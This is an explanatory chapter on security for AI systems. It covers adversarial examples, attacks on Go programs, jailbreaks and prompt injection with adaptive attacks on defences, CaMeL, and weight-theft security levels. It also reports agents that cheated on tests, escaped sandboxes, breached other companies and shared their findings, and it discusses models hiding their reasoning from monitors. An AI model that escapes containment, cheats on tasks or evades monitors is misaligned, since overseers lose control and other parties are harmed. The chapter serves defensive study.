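Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misread a picture by changing the picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the changed picture an *adversarial example*, and they made one from every picture they tried.

The search is an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the picture, *y* its correct label, and *L*(*x*, *y*) the network's error, which grows as the network moves away from the correct answer. The attacker looks for the change *d* that solves

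maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*), with ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit small enough to keep it inconspicuous. Szegedy and colleagues solved a close relative of this problem. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produced it.

Attackers with a copy of the network get much better feedback than a fuzzer does. They can calculate, for every pixel at once, whether making it slightly lighter would raise or lower the error. The small effects of changing each pixel add up. Suppose each of the 784 pixels affects the error equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in its harmful direction raises the error by 784 × 0.01 = 7.84 units, while random changes of the same size typically move it by only about 0.28 units, because most of the effects cancel out.

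On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, calculated changes averaging 0.065 per pixel made a network with two layers of 200 units misread every picture in its training set. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3 made it misread 4.3 per cent of pictures, so someone who tested it only with random noise would have thought it very robust.

Many adversarial examples also fool networks they were not made for. About 20 per cent of those made for this network fooled a smaller one, which random noise of 0.1 had never fooled. An attacker without a copy of the victim's network can therefore train a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the victim's network.

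Adversarial examples are dense, in the sense used earlier for software flaws, so correcting a few hundred would barely reduce the attacker's supply. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a more systematic remedy, *adversarial training*. At each step, the training procedure searches for the most harmful small change to each training example and adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. This makes networks more robust to the kinds of change used in training, but it can't rule out harmful changes that a better search would find.

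### Guarantees within a radius

*Certified robustness* gives such a guarantee for small changes. Suppose the network's score for "7" is 3 points above its next-highest score, and we can prove that a change of size *s* narrows this lead by at most 10*s* points. Then no change smaller than 3/10 = 0.3 can alter the answer. Like the proof about the login routine's buffer, this proof covers every input in the stated range.

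The range of changes that a proof covers is usually small. A simple proof multiplies together the most that each layer of the network could magnify a change. If each of ten layers could double it, the proof has to allow for a factor of 1,024, even if no real picture comes close to that. In the example, a change of size 0.3 spread evenly over 784 pixels is about 0.01 per pixel, a sixth of the change that made the network fail in the 2013 experiment.

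The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong. A rotated picture, or one with a sticker on it, is usually far outside the radius. The guarantee helps even less with text, because someone emailing the shop can write anything and has no reason to stay close to an innocent message.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a favourable case for testing whether networks stop failing in these ways once they are good enough at their task, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and the rules define exactly who has won. Players place stones and capture groups that they surround.

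In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but it could not see the network's weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

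This ordinary patch worked, but when the researchers repeated the search against the patched program, they found a different weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions before each move. At that setting, the new adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against it. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

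In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary and then trained KataGo against it. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network KataGo used. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

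| Defence | New attack | Positions the program examined per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Training on ring positions | a new trick, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
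| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the same newly trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defences failed, though some made attacks noticeably harder. The newly trained attack on the nine-round program used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the program's own training, but it hardly ever won once the program looked further ahead. Defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. The researchers think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

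Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to avoid after a short explanation. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular rings it trained on without learning the general idea, whereas a length check stops every overlong name because it tests the length itself. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Go should have been one of the easier games or tasks to make a program robust in. The digit reader has no precise definition of success, but Go's rules provide one, and the attacker can only make legal moves.

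### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most attacks on language models are *jailbreaks* or *prompt injections*. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody else plants text in the material the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tried a fixed list of known attacks, or automated searches not designed to beat that defence. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt by proposing some texts, scoring how close each comes to succeeding, and using the best to write better ones. They automated this in three ways, and also held a competition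 in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

| How the defence works | Success rate of automated attacks that adapted |
|---|---|
| Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of known prompt injections | 96% or more |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | over 90% for three detectors, 71% for a fourth |
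| Runs the task twice, with a different request the second time, and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Known attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against defences in the first row, and 2 per cent of the time against one defence in the second.

Another defence resembles StackGuard's canary. It gives a model the suspicious text and a secret word to repeat, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the word. The researchers found texts that changed the model's task while still getting it to repeat the word, much as a short overflow can change the login record without reaching the canary.

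On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time. With images, simple programs had long been better than people at finding attacks. The calculations that work on pixels are much less reliable for text, because a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects.

The shop can't use these success rates to predict how often a real attack would work. The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A stranger who can send only a few emails before somebody notices would succeed less often. The models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, are also old. But the results are good evidence against the near-zero rates the developers reported, because those rates depended on attackers who did not adapt.

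Even a defence that really stops 99 per cent of attacks may not be enough. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99 per cent a failing grade in security, because an attacker looks for the other 1 per cent. If each new text has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

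### Prompt injection and the buffer overflow

Suppose the shop has a language model that answers customers' emails and can look up orders. A stranger could send an email that tells the model to reply with another customer's address. The stranger's data would then act as an instruction, as the Morris worm's message to fingerd did.

David C warns against taking this comparison too far in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. W⊕X similarly separates data from instructions in a computer's memory.

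A language model has no such marking. It receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of *tokens*, or short pieces of text, and predicts which token comes next. Developers can label the email as data or train the model to give the shop's instructions priority, but the model may still follow instructions in the email. David C concludes that nobody may ever be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Schneier shares this doubt. In April 2026 he listed the question among five unknowns that will affect whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

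This argument is based on how current models work, and nobody has proved that a model could never keep the two kinds of text apart. Marking data would not fully solve the problem. Attackers got past W⊕X by reusing code that was already in memory, and a model that never followed instructions in an email could still treat a false statement in it as true.

David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that strangers can always trick into misusing its powers, so the shop should limit those powers. He endorses the rule that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, while the shop's model reads a stranger's email, it could look up only what the stranger is allowed to see.

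### Limiting what a deceived model can do

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this idea to tasks that do need more privileges. Suppose the shop's administrator asks her assistant to send the sales report to the accountant, whose address is in his latest email.

1. A planning model, which sees only her request, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the report there.
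2. A second model reads the email and returns an address. It can't send anything or take any other action.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before sending the report, it checks a rule, for example that reports may go only to approved addresses. If the address isn't on the list, it asks the administrator.

An instruction planted in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. But it can make the second model return the attacker's address. This resembles a data-only attack, and the rule in step 3 is meant to catch it. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but not the tracking, did not prevent it.

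Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) said CaMeL seemed to be an important advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test CaMeL, which five of that study's researchers had helped to design.

CaMeL's protection leaves some tasks unfinished. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that it completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI assistants. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower figure of 29 out of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. It tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which may explain part of the difference. None of 629 attacks succeeded against that version. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating assistants, calls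 the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

The 629 attacks came from a fixed set, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticise. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence than its score, but the design has gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL marks a value as secret if a program changes it because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged because of the secret, so anyone who sees the unchanged value can learn something. CaMeL also tries again after its rules block a plan, so an attacker could learn one bit from whether each attempt was blocked, and eventually learn the whole secret.

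Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that untrusted or secret data can't influence anything it shouldn't, apart from exceptions the programmer states openly and a few kinds of leak, such as through whether the program ever finishes. The proof covers the program that runs the model but not the model itself, just as seL4's proof covers only the kernel. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their assistant resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL's rules were off, and turning those rules on halved CaMeL's score.

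Somebody also has to write CaMeL's rules. CaMeL checks them one action at a time, so according to *CaMeLoT* (2026) it has no natural way to express a requirement about a whole task, such as that every customer must eventually get an answer. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as saying that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because users have to maintain the rules and may tire of requests for approval. An administrator who gets thirty requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

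These designs also do little to stop a deceived model from misleading people. If the administrator asks for a summary of a stranger's email, rules about sending reports won't stop the summary from repeating a false invoice or a request to change a supplier's bank details. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning the model's answers for such text, but the scanner would be another detector that attackers could adapt to. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool when the remaining risk is too high.

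## Protecting AI systems that run on insecure computers

AI companies have to protect their models before anyone has built a secure computer. They use chips nobody can fully inspect and software with undiscovered flaws, and a foreign government might bribe their staff. One task is to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights. Another is to keep an AI agent, a model that runs programs and uses other software on its own, within the systems it has permission to use.

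### Why weights are worth stealing

The weights of a leading model fill a terabyte or more of storage, and whoever copies them gets the result of all its training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring.

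Nobody can reset a stolen model as the shop could reset its passwords, so treating theft as an ordinary business cost works badly here.

RAND lists 38 ways to get access to an AI model's weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

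The trusted computing base includes everything that handles the unencrypted weights: the AI chips and their firmware, the computers that host them, and the software that runs the model. It also includes the systems that hold the encryption keys. Engineers don't usually count people as part of it, but an employee who can copy the weights can defeat the protection as thoroughly as a faulty kernel can.

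### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | access controls, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks | weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, two independent layers of security |
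| SL4 | standard operations by the leading state agencies | hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND did not say that SL5 was impossible in principle. SL5 also requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, not that it certainly would.

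The levels are informed judgements, not measurements, because they rest on interviews with 32 experts and a review of known attacks. The experts largely agreed about the security needed to stop weaker attackers, but not about the security needed to stop states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Known attacks can't settle this, because most advanced attacks never become public.

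The eight layers of SL5 also help much less if they don't fail independently, and an insider with wide access might get through several at once.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most detailed proposal for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the AI laboratories. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes keeping the weights in *weight enclaves*, small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how much data could leave per second.

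Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A public service that answers a million people at once, at 50 tokens a second each and about 32 bits per token, sends out 1.6 gigabits a second. A research laboratory might need far less bandwidth.

| Maximum outgoing rate | Time to copy the weights | Share copied in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 gigabits a second | 2.8 hours | 18% |
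| 100 kilobits a second | about 5 years | 0.001% |

At the lower rate, an attacker who controlled every computer in the enclave would still need about five years to send the weights out. The defender doesn't have to find the flaws in those computers, or even notice the attack. Even if the pessimists are right that an attacker can break into the system, the attacker still fails to get the weights. For weights, this is probably the best answer to the pessimists' argument, because it depends on one small device instead of millions of lines of code.

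The limit works only if the weights are much larger than anything the company needs to send out, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. At 100 kilobits a second, an enclave could serve only about 60 of those million people. The draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 15 months to get them out.

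Limiting how fast data can leave a computer does little to protect smaller secrets, since one megabyte of source code would still get out in 80 seconds. It also can't contain research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some valuable ideas in a brief conversation, and that these ideas are scattered across documents, code and people's memories.

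### Chips, cables and staff

A limit on the network also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk. The draft therefore requires guarded entrances, shielding against radio signals from the equipment, and the presence of two people in the most sensitive areas. It sorts staff into five levels of vetting. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents or needs help from governments.

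The draft requires an encrypted link between two sites to use two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. The second device receives only data that the first has already encrypted, so an attacker has to break both. The shop's three servers, by contrast, each held a copy of the password file, so breaking into one was enough. The draft still leaves open whether a long-distance link protected this way can withstand attack by a state.

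The chips are harder to secure. The draft calls for chips that decrypt the weights only internally, so that an attacker who controls the host computer sees nothing useful. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial suppliers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Adding such features to a chip takes years. Companies are also supposed to test a sample of chips, for example by checking that they reject unsigned code. Such a test can show that a protection works, but it can't rule out a back door added at the factory.

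Security this strict would also slow research. Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated in July 2025 that no company met even SL3. Outsiders can hardly check this, because companies keep many of their defences secret.

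Anthropic has published more about its security than most AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and employees. The standard covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques, so it does not cover a state that develops a new attack specifically against Anthropic.

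Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. This is the same economic problem, since a laboratory that accepts slower research is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much productivity it would lose. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had not given the same attention to physical security. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which reports this work, also says the company can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

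Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a second project, which protects integrity. If an intruder secretly altered a model after training, the company might keep using it. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The prototype would not detect tampering before or during training, because the altered weights would then be the official ones.

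The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the protection may arrive after the models that need it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner. The American government is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published for NIST in July, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security.

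### When the model is the attacker

A model might also try to copy its own weights out or sabotage research. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a kind of insider threat, but they leave specific defences against it to later versions of the standard.

Suppose the shop uses an agent to maintain its server. The assets now include the password file, every account the agent can use, and the computers of other companies it can reach. The attacker may be a stranger who misleads the agent through prompt injection, or the agent, pursuing its task by means nobody approved. Either way, the attacker starts inside, with permission to run code. The trusted computing base is the *sandbox*, the isolated virtual computer where the agent works, together with every service the sandbox can contact and the people who respond to alarms.

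In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) established that the models acted without human direction and used previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported that the agents had also reached other companies' systems and that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, analysed how the agents had worked together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

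The incident shows that such escapes are possible, but it is weak evidence of how often they will happen. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some carried on long after they had the answer they needed. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction may still be too little. If the rate of attacks fell from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a company should still expect 100 attacks in a million runs.

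The agents also shared what they found. Anderson's attacker works alone, but when many agents search the same sandbox, one discovery can let all of them out.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue that attacks in general no longer need a human who intends them. Companies train models to find vulnerabilities, then try to contain those models using the same flawed mechanisms that the models find vulnerabilities in. A sandbox that would contain an ordinary faulty program may fail to contain one that searches the sandbox for flaws.

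### Proofs and verified walls

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed constraining powerful AI with hardware that would run a program only if it came with a machine-checked proof that it met requirements people had set. A valid proof would hold even for a superintelligent system, because no system can do what is mathematically impossible.

Critics reply that proofs can't cover the physical and social systems where most of the harm would occur. Somebody might prove that a program sends messages only to a particular screen, but nobody can prove what the person reading the screen will do. A proof that a chemical recipe is harmless would need an accurate model of the human body. The hardware that checks the proofs must also match its description, and Spectre and Rowhammer showed how that can fail.

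The objection rules out proving that an AI will do no harm, but it doesn't rule out more modest proofs, such as a proof that code in one compartment can't read the memory of another. A small verified hypervisor could provide this isolation. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod use a hypervisor that encloses untrusted AI as an example of a system whose proof needs combined descriptions of the processor, language and compiler. Researchers have not yet finished these descriptions.

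Even a perfect hypervisor would probably not have prevented the July incident. The agents got out through a service that the sandbox let them use to install software. A hypervisor that correctly passes on permitted messages also passes on an attack hidden in one. The service therefore has to be as trustworthy as the hypervisor, or the agent has to do without it.

### Disconnection

An agent with no connections can't attack other companies over a network. But isolation also removes much of an agent's value, because people use agents to look things up, send messages and change software. Somebody still has to carry data in and results out, and RAND lists digital access to isolated networks among the known ways to steal a model's weights.

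Incoming data may contain an attack on the model. The draft SL5 standard requires automatic checks and human review before outside data enters, but Thiergart and colleagues say current detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

The limit on outgoing data protects weights well but hardly restrains an agent, because an attack can be very short. At 100 kilobits a second, an agent could send a message as long as the Morris worm's attack on fingerd in about a twentieth of a second.

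### Noticing in time

A defender who can't keep an attacker out may still catch them, because an intruder usually has to take many steps after getting in. If an attack takes 20 steps and a monitor has an independent 20 per cent chance of spotting each one, the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the July tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this attack, and the next attack may look different. The company now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

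Like the other detectors that Nasr and colleagues studied, monitors fail much more often once the attacker adapts. A model that learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning would evade the monitor at every step, so the 20 chances would no longer be independent. People can also fail to act on what they see. One OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this activity was.

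### What has to hold after a break-in

Detection is enough when somebody can stop the attack and undo the damage. If an agent wrecks its sandbox, the company can delete the sandbox and start again. But the company can't take back stolen weights or undo what an agent has done to another company's customers, so protection against those losses has to work even if detection fails completely.

| Task | What has to hold even if nobody notices the attack | What defenders need only slow down or detect |
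|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | the limit on outgoing data, and the ban on copies outside the enclave | break-ins to individual research computers |
| Containing an agent | no path from the sandbox to the weights, to powerful outside accounts or to the controls that stop the agent | cheating, damage inside the sandbox and attempts to escape |

The guarantees in the middle column are narrow enough that engineers can implement them with little software, test them thoroughly and, in some cases, prove them. They also make detection more useful. Under the 100-kilobit limit, a company that takes 30 minutes to respond loses about a thousandth of one per cent of the weights. Without the limit, the public service in the earlier example could lose nearly a fifth in that time.

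An agent that works on the outside world can't have all these restrictions, so its owner has to limit its irreversible actions. The shop's agent could write a new version of the server in a sandbox that contains no real passwords. The administrator could then test that version and install it herself, keeping the old one on a disk the agent can't reach. She might still miss a back door that the agent had hidden in the new version.
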